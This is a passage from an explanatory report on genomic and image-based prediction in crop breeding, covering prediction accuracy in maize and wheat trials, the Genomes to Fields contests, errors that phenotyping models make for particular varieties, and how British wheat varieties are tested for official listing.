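| Trait | CV2 | CV1 (new line) | CV0 (new environment) | CV00 (both new) |
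|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Test weight (grain density) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Heading date | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Plant height | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.21 or less |

For yield, prediction accuracy drops twice as much for a new environment as for a new line, and when both are new, the two losses add up. For plant height, accuracy drops more for a new line than for a new environment. A line that was tall in one place tended to be tall in the next, but its relatives' heights were little help in predicting its own. That may be partly because the height data were sparse, with only nine environments and typically about 70 lines in each.

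These correlations somewhat understate the models' accuracy. Measured yields include plot error, so even a perfect prediction of each line's true merit would correlate with them only as highly as the square root of heritability. In these trials, that maximum ranged from 0.57 to 0.93.

A correlation of 0.21 can still help a breeder choose among new lines before planting any of them. If predictions and yields are normally distributed with correlation r, and the breeder keeps the 10% of lines with the highest predictions, their average yield will be about 1.75 × r standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.9 standard deviations with the CV2 accuracy and 0.37 with the CV00 accuracy.

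A breeder who uses genomic prediction to select lines for a new environment can still miss most of the best ones. *Selection-aware metrics provide complementary decision-level information in plant genomic prediction* trained models on maize in one environment and tested them in another. The best model's predictions had an average within-environment correlation of 0.41 with the observed values, but its top 5% included only a fifth of the plants that were actually in the top 5%.

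In maize, new varieties seem to be the harder problem. Hu and colleagues tested their model, MegaLMM, on three traits in the North American trials. They calculated correlations within groups of hybrids that shared one parent and one environment:

| Test | Correlation, range over three traits |
|---|---|
| Missing combinations (CV2) | 0.40–0.57 |
| New hybrids, known environments (CV1) | 0.28–0.41 |
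| Known hybrids, new trials | 0.36–0.57 |
| Known hybrids, new states | 0.36–0.57 |
| New hybrids, new years | 0.08–0.26 |

The rows use different training and test sets, so small differences between their results mean little. But known hybrids were about as predictable in a state with no training trials as in a new trial at a familiar site. Hu and colleagues point out that yields in most environments were positively correlated, and that the trials included some hybrids that did badly almost everywhere. Those hybrids are easy to identify in any state, but predicting which of several elite hybrids will yield the most would probably be harder.

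The cowpea detector's performance fell by less than two percentage points on new genotypes. The drop is far larger for genomic prediction because a genomic model has to predict how a new variety differs from its relatives, while a detector only has to recognize a flower, which looks much the same on a related plant.

### The Genomes to Fields contests

Researchers who hold back their own data for testing can look at it again whenever a model performs poorly. Genomes to Fields, a public maize research project, avoided this in 2022 by holding a contest before it released that season's yields. Participants received results from 2014 to 2021, covering 4,683 hybrids, and had to predict the 2022 yields. *Genomes to Fields 2022 Maize genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Lima, Washburn and colleagues, 2023) describes the data.

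The test covered 548 hybrids in 26 environments. Only 43 of the hybrids had been in earlier trials, so this was mostly a CV00 test, though none of the sites were new. The score was the root mean square error in each environment, averaged over environments. Each team could submit up to five times and saw its score after each attempt.

*Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 of the 128 registered teams finished. A team from the seed company Corteva won with an error of 2.329 tonnes per hectare, on yields that averaged about 10. The top ten teams' errors were within 0.215 tonnes per hectare of each other, and their methods ranged from the linear models that breeders have long used to machine learning with decision trees. The seventh-place team combined a deterministic model with deep learning. Averaging the predictions of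 the top two teams would have beaten both, with an error of 2.288.

| Place | Team | Error (t/ha) | Within-environment r | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLAC (Corteva) | 2.329 | 0.357 | 0.631 |
| 2 | igorkf | 2.345 | undefined | 0.600 |
| 5 | CGM | 2.391 | 0.353 | 0.587 |
| 6 | Purdue | 2.402 | 0.161 | 0.631 |
| 13 | DataJanitors | 2.587 | 0.256 | 0.644 |
| 18 | DeepCropVision | 2.739 | −0.131 | 0.388 |

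The second-place team in the plant breeding contest used no genetic data directly, though it may have had a little indirectly because the project used some to prepare the environmental data. The team predicted the same yield for every hybrid in an environment, so it did not rank the hybrids, and its within-environment correlation is undefined. DeepCropVision's predictions had a moderate pooled correlation even though, on average, they ranked hybrids slightly worse than chance.

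The winners understood the scoring, so they concentrated on predicting each site's average, mainly from its yields in earlier years, and modeled the hybrids separately. They averaged their first model with a much simpler GBLUP model for their final submission, which raised the within-environment correlation from about 0.27 to 0.36. They later concluded that most of their ability to rank hybrids came from the GBLUP model.

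Washburn and colleagues recommended scoring future contests by correlation if the aim is to help breeders. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and rules of the next round, which adopted this scoring. Participants trained on data from 2014 to 2023 and predicted the 2024 yields of 1,063 hybrids at 23 locations. The team with the highest correlation averaged over locations won, so predicting site averages did not improve a team's score. Under the same rule, the Corteva team would still have won in 2022, but Purdue would have fallen from 6th to 15th. The paper does not give the winning score for 2024.

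### Improvements made after the answers were public

Two papers from 2026 report beating the 2022 winner. Potze and colleagues suspected that neural networks trained directly on yield rely too heavily on environmental data, because environments account for most of the variance in yield. Their method, SINN, splits the training yields into a hybrid effect, an environment effect and a remainder that includes the interaction between the two. It then trains a separate network on each part and adds the three predictions. In *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks*, Morshedian and Domaratzki (2026) represent genetic and weather features as connected nodes in a graph and let the model learn which connections matter.

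Both papers use the pooled error, which is 2.46 for the contest winner.

| Model | Pooled error (t/ha) | Pooled r | Within-environment r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 2.46 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GBLUP with environments and interactions | 2.90 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| SINN | 2.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Morshedian and Domaratzki's best model | 2.21 | 0.69 | no average given |

The second row is a standard breeding method that Potze and colleagues ran as a baseline. Its pooled error would have placed it around 20th in the contest, but it ranks hybrids as well as SINN and slightly better than the winner. Most of the progress on this benchmark has therefore been in predicting which sites yield well. Morshedian and Domaratzki's model has by far the lowest error, but without an average within-environment correlation, a breeder can't tell whether it would help choose a hybrid.

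Both teams could also see the 2022 yields, which the project had published by 2023. Potze and colleagues used them only to evaluate finished models. Morshedian and Domaratzki say they did the same, but their tuning section describes a procedure that uses 2022 as the test year, so it is unclear whether those results influenced any settings. Even researchers who never train on the test data can try several designs and publish the one that does best on it. Washburn and colleagues note that a model that does very badly on the test data may be unpublishable. An improvement of 0.06 tonnes on a single season whose yields were already public is therefore weaker evidence than the original contest result.

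Potze and colleagues also separated known hybrids from new ones in the 2022 test. SINN's within-environment correlation was 0.59 for known hybrids and 0.34 for new ones, which supports the earlier evidence that new maize hybrids are hard to predict. Only 43 hybrids were known, though, and they may have differed from one another more than the new ones did.

In Chinese maize trials, SINN's pooled correlation was 0.79, higher than in North America, but its correlation within environments was lower, at 0.30. Someone comparing only the pooled correlations would wrongly conclude that SINN was better at choosing varieties in China.

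### When weather and soil data help

To predict yields in a new environment, a model needs data describing that environment, which breeders call environmental covariates. These include rainfall, temperature and soil properties, sometimes calculated separately for each growth stage.

A common method multiplies the relatedness of two varieties by the weather similarity of two environments. If the relatedness is 0.5 and the weather similarity is 0.8, the model assumes that the varieties' interaction effects in those environments have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A variety whose relatives did unusually well in past hot springs therefore gets a higher prediction for the next hot spring.

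Covariates are good at predicting which environments yield well. Using only environmental data, SINN reached a pooled correlation of 0.53, and adding the hybrids' DNA raised it to 0.58. But a breeder choosing between varieties needs covariates that predict the interaction between variety and environment. Adding SINN's interaction network raised the pooled correlation only to 0.59. When Potze and colleagues tested that network separately on new hybrids in new environments, its predictions had a correlation of 0.07 with the actual remainders. Noise in those remainders would limit even a perfect model to about 0.51.

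Results for wheat are similar. For Acharya and colleagues, adding weather data to a model that already included interactions raised the yield correlation for missing combinations only from 0.50 to 0.51. In new environments, the model with no interactions at all predicted yield best. (The paper's abstract says that an interaction model was best there, but its detailed results show otherwise for yield.)

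Dhakal, Sniadower and colleagues (2026), in *Improving genomic prediction in wheat with random regression models*, report much larger gains, but mainly for known environments. They tested weather covariates on 1,683 wheat lines in 71 Uruguayan environments. For new lines in known environments, the best covariates raised the correlation from about 0.23 to 0.47. Part of this gain may come from predicting differences between environments. Dhakal and colleagues describe removing those differences for another model, but not for the two compared here.

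For new environments they calculated the correlation within each one, and the gain almost disappeared. The median correlation was 0.418 without covariates, and the best of 38 covariate combinations raised it by 0.021. No combination improved predictions in more than 41 of the 71 environments, and some made them much worse. The paper's abstract says that at least one model improved predictions in over 89% of environments, but that figure depends on choosing the best combination for each environment after seeing the results, whereas a breeder has to choose before the season.

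A breeder also doesn't know the season's weather at planting. The contest participants were given the 2022 weather, so their predictions could not have been made at planting. A breeder could instead run a model with the weather from many past years and choose lines that do well in most of them.

In Hu and colleagues' simulations, covariates helped most when interactions were strong and the covariates measured their causes. Learning those causes requires data from many environments. The maize data contain more than 100,000 plots but only about 217 environments, and all the plots in an environment share the same weather. There are even fewer seasons than environments. Acharya and colleagues found that two North Carolina sites in the same year had more similar weather than one site in two different years, so data from many sites may still cover only a few kinds of season.

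Potze and colleagues therefore suggest using more environments and growing fewer varieties in each, much as Kamangir and colleagues advise for labelling images. This leaves more gaps in the table of results, but predicting the missing results is the CV2 task, usually the easiest of the four.

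## Can a phenotyping model's errors make breeders choose the wrong variety?

A breeder's statistics depend on the accuracy of the measurements, some of which now come from vision models. If a model misreads one variety more than another, adding plots won't correct the error, because the model makes the same mistake in every plot.

### Four kinds of error

The head count that a model reports for a plot is a sum:

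measured count = true count + environment error + variety error + interaction error + random error

| Error | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | low sun adds false heads in every plot | none on the ranking within a trial |
| Variety | the model misses one variety's small heads everywhere | passes for genetic merit |
| Interaction | a late variety's heads are still emerging on the day of the photographs | looks like G×E |
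| Random | a gust of wind blurs one picture | averages out over more plots |

Environment error matters only when a breeder compares varieties from different trials, and breeders can correct for it using check varieties grown in both. Interaction error averages out over more environments, but not over more plots in the same environment. If breeders always take photographs before the late varieties have finished heading, the resulting error recurs every year and becomes a variety error.

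A model can rank varieties in the wrong order if its error differs between them. Suppose variety A has 400 heads per square metre and variety B has 360. A's heads are small, so the model misses 20% of them and counts 320, while it misses only 5% of B's and counts 342. A has 40 more heads per square metre than B, but the model counts 22 fewer. If the model misses 5% of B's heads, the ranking reverses when it misses more than 14.5% of A's.

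Adding plots makes the trial more likely to rank the wrong variety first. If random error has a standard deviation of 30 heads per plot, a trial with one plot of each variety correctly ranks A first 30% of the time, by luck. That falls to 15% with four plots of each and 2% with 16.

Variety error can also raise heritability, because the formula counts it as a true difference between varieties. Suppose the true differences among varieties have a variance of 400, and so does the random error in their averages. Heritability is then 400/800, or 0.50. If the model adds variety errors with a variance of 400, unrelated to the true counts, the calculation gives 800/1,200, or 0.67. But the correlation between measured and true averages falls from 0.71 to 0.58, so the breeder is choosing less accurately with a trait that looks more heritable. (If the model misses most heads in the varieties that have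 the most, as in the example of A and B, the errors can shrink the measured differences and lower heritability instead.)

### Counting heads in Australia and France

David and colleagues tested how well the winning detector from the 2021 Global Wheat Challenge counted wheat heads in breeding plots. In Australia, two people counted the heads inside a frame in each plot, and the detector counted them in a photograph cropped to the same frame. In France, people counted heads along short stretches of row, while the photographs covered other parts of the plot. The French photographs came from the same sessions as some training images, but from a different camera.

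| | Australia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 185 | 163 |
| Sessions | 5 | 6 |
| Typical error (RMSE), heads per m² | 56.6 (20.5%) | 77.1 (16.7%) |
| Average bias, heads per m² | +19.8 | −9.3 |
| R² | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The detector overcounted heads by about 7% in Australia and undercounted them by about 2% in France. Pooling the two sets makes the detector look better because the biases partly cancel, leaving +6.1, and R² rises to 0.81, higher than in either country. As with pooled correlations for yield, the rise in R² comes largely from the difference between places. The French plots had about 460 heads per square metre and the Australian plots about 280.

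Some of the error comes from human counting. Hand-labelled counts of the heads in the Australian photographs also differed from the field counts by 20.5%. The field counters didn't mark heads as they went, so they could easily miss some or count them twice. David and colleagues estimate that the detector was closer to the truth than the field counts were. But their method assumes that the errors in the three counts are independent, and the labeller and the detector used the same photographs, so both would miss a hidden head.

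The detectors' counting errors also varied between the challenge's own sessions, from roughly 10% to more than 200% of the average count. The worst cases include an Australian session with many images without heads. David and colleagues list several reasons detection was harder in some sessions, including harsh light, low resolution, bent heads with awns (long bristles) and heads that had not fully emerged. Light and resolution affect all varieties in a session, but bending, awns and emergence differ between varieties.

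The heads the detectors missed were about 35% smaller than average, so small-headed varieties are probably at a disadvantage. David and colleagues don't report errors by variety, which would show the size of that disadvantage. They consider the detector good enough to replace hand counts under well-defined conditions, and two French institutes already use it. But they say it needs significant improvement before it can identify small differences between varieties.

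### How much error follows the variety

The clearest measurement comes from greenhouse maize. In *Conventional and hyperspectral time-series imaging of maize lines*, Liang, Pandey and colleagues (2017) estimated the weight of plants from 32 lines by counting plant pixels in photographs, then cut and weighed most of the plants. The estimates correlated with the true weights at about 0.91, yet genetic differences between the lines accounted for 58% of the error. Plants of the same apparent size can differ in weight, for example because some lines have more stem and less leaf. A better model using several kinds of image raised the correlation to 0.958, but 63% of its remaining error was genetic.

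Those percentages are somewhat too high. Liang and colleagues weighed about four plants per line, and averages of four plants differ by chance even when all the error is random. Their formula would therefore attribute about 25% of purely random error to genetics. Correcting for this lowers the two percentages to roughly 44% and 51%, which is still a large share.

The same pixel count had a correlation of 0.97 with weight in another set of plants from only two lines. Liang and colleagues think the lower genetic diversity explains the better result. A developer who validates a model on a few varieties may therefore overestimate how well it will compare hundreds.

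Bi, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in pigs in *Impact of Trait Measurement Error on Quantitative Genetic Analysis*. They estimated the weights of more than 600 pigs from overhead depth images and compared the estimates with scale weights. The heritability of the error was between 0 and 0.03. With three of the four image methods, the ten genetic markers most strongly linked to scale weight were all among the top 100 for image weight.

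However, Bi and colleagues define the error in their genetic analysis as an absolute difference, which ignores its direction. If the camera overestimated the weight of one family of pigs by 2 kg and underestimated another's by 2 kg, both would have an error of 2 kg and the analysis would miss the bias. The agreement on markers is better evidence that the image weights are safe to use. Bi and colleagues also cite a sorghum study in which 27% to 59% of the error in plant height was genetic, even though the height estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with hand measurements.

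Other crop studies report errors by variety without showing whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Segmentation and counting of wheat spike grains* reports that one counting method's average absolute error ranged from 1.6 grains per head in one wheat variety to 4.1 in another, based on 50 images across five varieties. If the larger errors are all undercounts, the variety will rank too low, but if they go in both directions, they will cancel out over many heads. *Biomass prediction and shoot growth characterization of single-staked yam plants* (2026) also finds that accuracy differs between genotypes and suggests that canopy shape may be the reason.

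The usual ways of validating a measurement can miss variety error. In *To have value, comparisons of high-throughput phenotyping methods need statistical tests*, McGrath, Siebers and colleagues (2024) object to relying on correlation because it can't show which of two methods is more precise. They had five people measure the height of each sorghum plot and ran a laser scanner through it five times. The two methods had a correlation of 0.98, but only the repeated measurements showed that the scanner was more consistent.

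McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend testing bias and variance separately. This is an improvement, but they average bias over all plots, so an overcount in one variety could cancel an undercount in another. Repeated measurements don't reveal errors specific to a variety either, because a model can make the same error every time. To find them, a breeder would need to average the signed errors for each variety.

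### High heritability as a misleading sign

Researchers often use heritability to judge an image-based trait. *The FIP 1.0 Data Set* (2025), a collection of wheat images from six years, uses it as a quality check on the grounds that a good method gives values specific to each genotype. Variety errors are also specific to each genotype, so this check can miss them.

D'Argaignon, Lopez-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *High-throughput phenotyping of wheat ear surface area and ear density*, ran the challenge's winning detector on images from a field robot with its own flashes. They grew ten wheat varieties in 12 environments at two French stations. The detector's head counts differed from hand counts by 12%, and heritability was 0.92 for the detector's counts and 0.87 for the hand counts. D'Argaignon and colleagues conclude that image counts can safely replace hand counts.

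Part of the higher heritability is surely a real improvement, because the robot photographed a much larger area than people could count, which reduces random error. The disagreement between the methods also fell from 16% in 2022 to 8–11% in 2023, when technicians counted twice the share of each hand sample. This suggests that much of the earlier error was probably in the hand counts.

But comparing heritabilities can't rule out variety error, and D'Argaignon and colleagues don't report each variety's average signed error in head count. Their data could help test for this error. With 213 plots, or about 21 per variety, each average would have a standard error of about 12 heads per square metre, which is small enough to detect a bias of around 25 heads, or 5%.

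Their measurements of head area show that heritability can be badly misleading. The reference method was a planimeter, which measures the area of heads cut from the plants. It detected awns inconsistently, and for some awned plots it gave two or three times the area measured from the images.

| | Mauguio, 2023 | Auzeville, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on awned varieties | 56% | 18% |
| Heritability of planimeter area | 0.95–0.96 | 0.77–0.93 |

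Heritability was higher at the station where the planimeter was less reliable. D'Argaignon and colleagues say the awns "probably increased artificially the heritability" there by exaggerating the differences between awned and awnless varieties. Among awned varieties, planimeter area explained 18% of the variation in grain weight per head, while the image estimate explained 74%. Here the vision model corrected an error in the hand measurement that depended on the variety.

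An accurate image trait can still mislead breeders if they use it as a substitute for another trait. For each extra square centimetre of head area, grain weight per head rose by 0.39 grams in the variety Sacramento but by only 0.16 to 0.18 grams in three others. A breeder who used the same conversion from head area to grain weight for all varieties would add an error that differs between varieties.

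*Above-Ground Biomass Estimation in Oats Using UAV Remote Sensing and Machine Learning* reports that two measures of greenness from drone images were more heritable than biomass at all three locations. But their correlation with biomass was not consistently significant, so a breeder could have selected reliably for greenness without gaining much biomass.

### Do the rankings hold in a new year or place?

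*UAV remote sensing for yield prediction in staple crops* (2026), a review of 70 drone studies, warns that random splits can overstate accuracy in this field too. For example, *High-Throughput Measurements of Stem Characteristics to Estimate Ear Density and Above-Ground Biomass* describes a wheat stem detector whose precision and recall were above 90% in the experiments that supplied its training images, but significantly lower in others.

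Some researchers use stricter tests. For soybean yield, *Development of Optimized Phenomic Predictors for Efficient Plant Breeding Decisions* describes holding out one of four environments at a time and testing only on plant lines absent from training. *Temporal phenomic predictions from unoccupied aerial systems can outperform genomic predictions* describes a similar test for maize hybrids, with one trial for training and another as the new environment. A single pair of trials can't show how much the result would vary between environments.

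A soybean breeding program provides more direct evidence about selection. Breeders chose 1,773 of 11,473 lines in 2018 and grew them in yield trials the next year. *Improve Soybean Variety Selection Accuracy Using UAV-Based High-Throughput Phenotyping Technology* reports that a model using drone images selected 71% of the lines the breeders chose. Agreement with breeders doesn't prove that the model is right, but the 2019 yields offer an independent check. Among the lines the breeders had chosen, those the model also selected from 2018 images yielded significantly more than those it didn't. The model's selections were therefore informative about yield in a new season. The comparison can't show whether the model would have selected good lines that the breeders discarded, because those lines were not in the 2019 trials.

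Loayza, Ninanya and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of late blight severity in a large panel of potato genotypes*, flew a drone over 2,745 potato breeding clones and 492 genebank accessions in Peru. Selections based on the images agreed much better with the field rankings once late blight was well advanced. Both trials were at one site in one season, so they can't show whether the model would work elsewhere. At another site, the model might mistake the early yellowing of an early-maturing clone for disease.

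### When a cheap, imperfect measure is good enough

A breeder doesn't need perfect measurements to make progress. If photographing plots is much cheaper than counting by hand, the breeder can test many more lines, and the larger choice may outweigh the errors. Breeders can calculate the expected gain from one round of selection:

gain = selection intensity × genetic correlation × √heritability × genetic standard deviation

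Selection intensity measures how far above average the chosen lines are, and it rises as the breeder keeps a smaller share of the lines. The genetic correlation is the correlation between the genetic effects on the measured trait and those on the trait the breeder wants. Variety error lowers this correlation even while raising heritability.

Suppose a breeder can count heads by hand in 200 lines or photograph 2,000, and keeps the best ten either way. If both measures have a heritability of 0.8, the gains, in genetic standard deviations, are:

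| Method | Lines | Genetic correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand counts | 200 | 1.0 | 1.84 |
| Images | 2,000 | 0.8 | 2.07 |
| Images | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.55 |

Selecting from images works better if the genetic correlation is above about 0.71. In the earlier example, where the model's errors for each variety varied as much as the true differences between varieties, the correlation would be almost exactly 0.71, so testing ten times as many lines would bring no benefit.

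Some evidence suggests that real correlations can be high enough. *High-Throughput Field Imaging and Basic Image Analysis in a Wheat Breeding Programme* compares digital and visual scores in six trials. The digital scores were generally at least as heritable as the visual ones, and the genetic correlation between the two was higher than the raw correlation for all traits but one, which suggests that much of the disagreement was random. *Comparing Genome-Wide Association Study Results from Different Measurements of an Underlying Phenotype* reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between image and hand measurements of maize tassels. Given the heritabilities of the two methods, even a perfect genetic correlation would produce raw correlations of only about 0.87 to 0.91, so variety error was probably small.

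The correlation has to hold among the lines the breeder is comparing and in the environments where farmers will grow the variety. A detector may separate old varieties with few heads from modern ones with many, but fail to rank 50 modern lines that differ mainly in head size. The breeder also has to spend the savings on more lines or more environments, since photographing the same 200 lines in the same environments would only add error.

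Breeders can limit the damage by using a fast measurement first and a more accurate one later. McGrath and colleagues suggest this for leaf area, which their scanner underestimated but measured about ten times faster than the standard instrument. The scanner could pick out a group of good lines from a large trial, and the slower instrument could then find the best of them. The first selection has to keep plenty of lines, because a line like variety A won't be measured again once the breeder has discarded it.

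Selecting on the same model's output over several generations is riskier. In each generation, the breeder would favor lines whose heads are easy to detect as well as lines with more heads. As those lines become the parents of the next generation, the measured counts could keep rising faster than the true ones. Hand counts on a sample of lines in each generation would reveal the gap, provided the sample includes lines the model ranked low.

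## What must a new variety pass before sale, and what must a vision tool pass?

In Britain, a new wheat variety must go through at least two years of trials to get on the official list, and a breeder who sells its seed before it is listed can be prosecuted. A company needs no comparable permission to sell a weed detector or a disease app, although these products can fail in a new season or region for similar reasons.

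### A winter wheat candidate in the field

British officials check that a new variety is distinct from existing varieties, uniform and stable over generations. They separately measure its value for cultivation and use (VCU), which covers yield, disease resistance and grain quality. According to the Animal and Plant Health Agency's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015), VCU trials normally last at least two years and compare candidates with varieties already on the list.

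For the 2027 harvest, a winter wheat breeder had to apply by 31 August 2026 and deliver seed by 15 September, according to *Add a new plant variety to the Great Britain and Northern Ireland*. *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026) lists the 17 sites where the candidates will grow, from Kent to Angus. All 17 grow wheat with fungicide, and six also grow it without. The soil must be uniform and typical of local cereal land, and the site must not have been used for a trial the year before.

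Each site grows at least two plots of every variety. The harvested area of each treated plot must be at least 19 square metres if there are two plots per variety, or 15 if there are three or four. Five control varieties grow among the candidates: RGT Hexton and Champion for animal feed, Skyfall and KWS Extase for bread, and Bamford for biscuits. In a trial with 15 or more varieties, statisticians usually divide each complete set of plots into smaller blocks to correct for soil differences within the set.

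The agency also checks that the trial seed is the variety the breeder applied to list. It selects samples for comparison at the center that tests distinctness. If more than 10% of a candidate's plants are of the wrong type, its VCU results are invalid.

Natural disease varies from year to year, so a susceptible variety could go undetected through two dry seasons. To prevent this, pathologists plant rows of a highly susceptible wheat beside the candidates and infect those rows with yellow rust, a fungal disease. They use up to four strains, chosen each year to represent the important ones in Britain. Second-year candidates are also tested for eyespot, a disease of the stem base, in six plots at each of two sites.

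### From plot weights to a listing decision

After harvest, the statisticians at BioSS look for implausible yields. They subtract the yield their model predicts for each plot from the actual yield, then divide by the typical size of such differences. *United Kingdom Variety List Trials* requires them to ask the grower about any plot where the result is above 2.8 or below −2.8. About 1% of good plots would fall outside those limits by chance, so an unusual value alone is not enough reason to delete a plot.

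An inspector visits every trial at least once, usually between May and July for cereals, and rates it from "good" to "proposed abandonment". After harvest, the inspecting organization consults the grower and decides whether to exclude any results as unreliable or unrepresentative. It pays special attention to trials whose results differ from the rest. This can catch mixed-up plots, but results can also differ because of unusual weather. Excluding a trial for that reason would hide the interaction between variety and environment that the trials are meant to sample.

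Niab, a crop research institute, then compares the candidates with varieties already on the list. Under *United Kingdom National List Trials* (2015), a government committee judges whether a candidate's value is satisfactory relative to those varieties. There is no fixed yield requirement, so the standard rises as the listed varieties improve.

The agency publishes the proposed decision in a monthly gazette. Anyone who disagrees has 14 days to object, and can later appeal to an independent tribunal. A listing lasts until the end of the tenth year after the variety was added. The breeder can then ask to extend it by sending the company's details and the variety's name, type and reference number, without new trial results.

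Two years of trials at 17 sites average out site effects well, but season effects less well. With three plots per site and the illustrative variances from the earlier heritability example, heritability would be 0.80, and a third year would raise it to 0.85.

### Breeders who test their own varieties

The British Society of Plant Breeders, the breeders' trade association, organizes these trials for every crop except potatoes, under official supervision. Its members have an interest in the results. DSV, Elsoms Wheat, KWS, Limagrain and RAGT between them run six of the 17 winter wheat sites. AHDB's *Winter wheat varieties not added to the recommended list* lists each of them, or a company in the same group, as a wheat breeder.

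A breeder would struggle to gain much by cheating at one site. If it inflated its own variety's yield there by 5%, the variety's average over 17 sites would rise by only 0.3%. The result might also stand out from the results at the other 16, and rival breeders have good reason to complain. BioSS designs the trials and analyzes the plot data, so the breeder can't choose the best plots for its own variety.

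Disease scores are easier to bias than yields. A combine weighs grain the same way whatever the variety, but a person judging by eye how much of a leaf is infected may be influenced by knowing whose wheat it is. The trial seed carries the variety's name or the breeder's reference, and the growers receive a list that matches varieties to plots. Hiding the names from the people who score disease would remove that influence and take little effort.

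Official audits cover less than the inspections. Government representatives visit about 10% of trials of major crops each year, which would be about two of the 17 wheat sites. The grower receives the checklist in advance, and someone from the breeders' society should attend. A visit can reveal a badly managed trial but is less likely to reveal deliberate favoritism. Niab also has overlapping roles, since it runs five of the wheat sites, coordinates the disease tests and reviews the final data.

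The arrangement therefore protects fairly well against one breeder favoring its own variety, but less well against an interest that all breeders share, such as keeping the listing standard low. Protection against a shared interest depends more on the independence of the government committee than on who harvests the trial plots.

### Why farmers want a second list

The official list contains many varieties, and being on it doesn't mean a variety is among the best. Farmers therefore also use the Recommended Lists, published by the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which is funded by a levy on farmers. Testing for these lists takes up to three more years, according to BioSS.

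*How a vast data set guides variety recommendations* (Gosling, 2025) reports 31 fungicide-treated winter wheat trials for the 2025 harvest. The full data set, which includes the official listing trials, covers more than 80 yield trials for candidates and more than 300 for long-established controls. A committee drawn from across the grain supply chain weighs yield with and without fungicide, disease resistance, standing power and grain quality. It can reject a high-yielding variety for one serious weakness, or recommend a lower-yielding one for a strength the others lack.

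Over the past 15 years, the committee has increased the weights on disease resistance and on yield without fungicide because farmers wanted more resilient varieties. FarmingUK's *New wheat hits 100% untreated yield benchmark in AHDB crop lists* (2026) highlights a wheat on the newest list that yielded as much without fungicide as the controls did with it. A farmer who sprays a full program anyway gains less from that trait, so one overall ranking can't suit every farmer.

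These trials continue after a variety goes on sale, which proved important in 2025. Many British wheats relied on the gene Yr15 for resistance to yellow rust. In May that year, the country's disease survey reported strains that could overcome this resistance, according to the wheat research network WGIN (2026). Because the fungus had changed, old test results no longer described how the same varieties would perform.

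AHDB issued revised disease ratings during the 2025 trials (*The new Recommended Lists (RL) is packed full of options*, 2025). For the next list, it based yellow rust ratings on 2025 data alone instead of the usual three years (Farmers Guardian, *'Extraordinary' yield jump in the latest winter wheat Recommended List*). A hypothetical variety that scored 9, 9 and then 3 out of 9 would average 7 over three years, even though farmers now face the strain that reduced it to 3. One year's score is noisier, but the older data were misleading in this case.

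### Do the rankings hold on farms?

The most direct comparison of trial and farm yields comes from Poland. *Consistency of Yield Ranking and Adaptability Patterns of Winter Wheat Cultivars* (Studnicki, Kang and colleagues, 2019) compared the yields of 12 wheat varieties in official trials at 49 locations with yields from about 400 farms a year. The trials used two levels of management. The moderate level included about 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare and no fungicide against leaf disease. The intensive level added 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare, fungicide and a spray to keep the crop upright.

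Under moderate management, the correlation between trial and farm rankings was above 0.60 in three of the six regions and about 0.40 or less in the others. Under intensive management, it reached about 0.60 in only one region. Few Polish farmers manage wheat so intensively, which may explain why those trials matched farm rankings less closely.

With only 12 varieties, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the regions with 0.60 and 0.40 may not really differ. Farmers also chose their own varieties, and if the better farmers preferred certain ones, those varieties would look better than they are. Studnicki and colleagues suggest that some trial sites represent their regions badly, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

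In Germany, progress in trials reaches farms, at least on average. Laidig and colleagues found that wheat yields rose by 24% in official trials between 1983 and 2014 and by 32% on farms. Farms started from lower yields, so their larger percentage rise may not mean they gained more grain. Two extra tonnes per hectare, for example, are 24% of 8.3 tonnes but 32% of 6.3. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* also finds that good and bad years in German trials largely match those on farms. But trial and farm averages can rise together even if the trials often rank the best current varieties in the wrong order.

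*Breeding progress, variation, and correlation of grain and quality traits* reports that hybrid rye in German trials yielded 83% more than the national farm average for rye in 2014. German farmers grow much of their rye on poor, sandy soil, where trial rankings may not hold. The farm average also includes older types of variety.

Testing on farms can help. For *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment*, researchers gave 1,165 Ethiopian farmers small packs of seed, each with three of 41 test wheats and one commercial variety. Predictions from the farmers' plots could be more accurate for other farms than those from research stations. But a trial on one farm in one year is not enough. In *Developing high-quality value-added cereals for organic systems in the US Upper Midwest*, one wheat line beat a commercial variety on a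 Wisconsin farm in 2020 and lost to it there in 2021.

### What the testing costs, and the American alternative

Breeders pay fees for official listing, and these are most burdensome for varieties with small markets. The Recommended Lists are an additional cost. AHDB values the project at £23.4 million for 2021 to 2026, or about £4.7 million a year, and pays £9.5 million of the total. The previous five years cost £20.3 million.

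The greater complaint is delay, most of which comes from waiting for wheat to grow. Once the harvest data arrive, the official timetable allows 40 working days for all the analysis, meetings and publication. A candidate first harvested in 2027 would complete its two official years in 2028. If it then needed one more season for the Recommended List, it would first appear there in late 2029.

The German figures give a rough estimate of the yield lost to a one-year delay. Trial yields rose by about 0.8% of their 1983 level each year. If better varieties caused all of that rise, a farmer who always buys the newest variety would lose somewhat less than 1% of yield. Most farmers would lose less, because they adopt varieties slowly. Even the varieties that came to cover more than a tenth of the German wheat area took about eight years from their first trial to reach that share.

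The benefit is harder to measure. More than 100 winter wheats enter the German trials each year, and only 15–20% reach the market after three years. But breeders withdraw some candidates themselves, and might have dropped many of the others even without a law.

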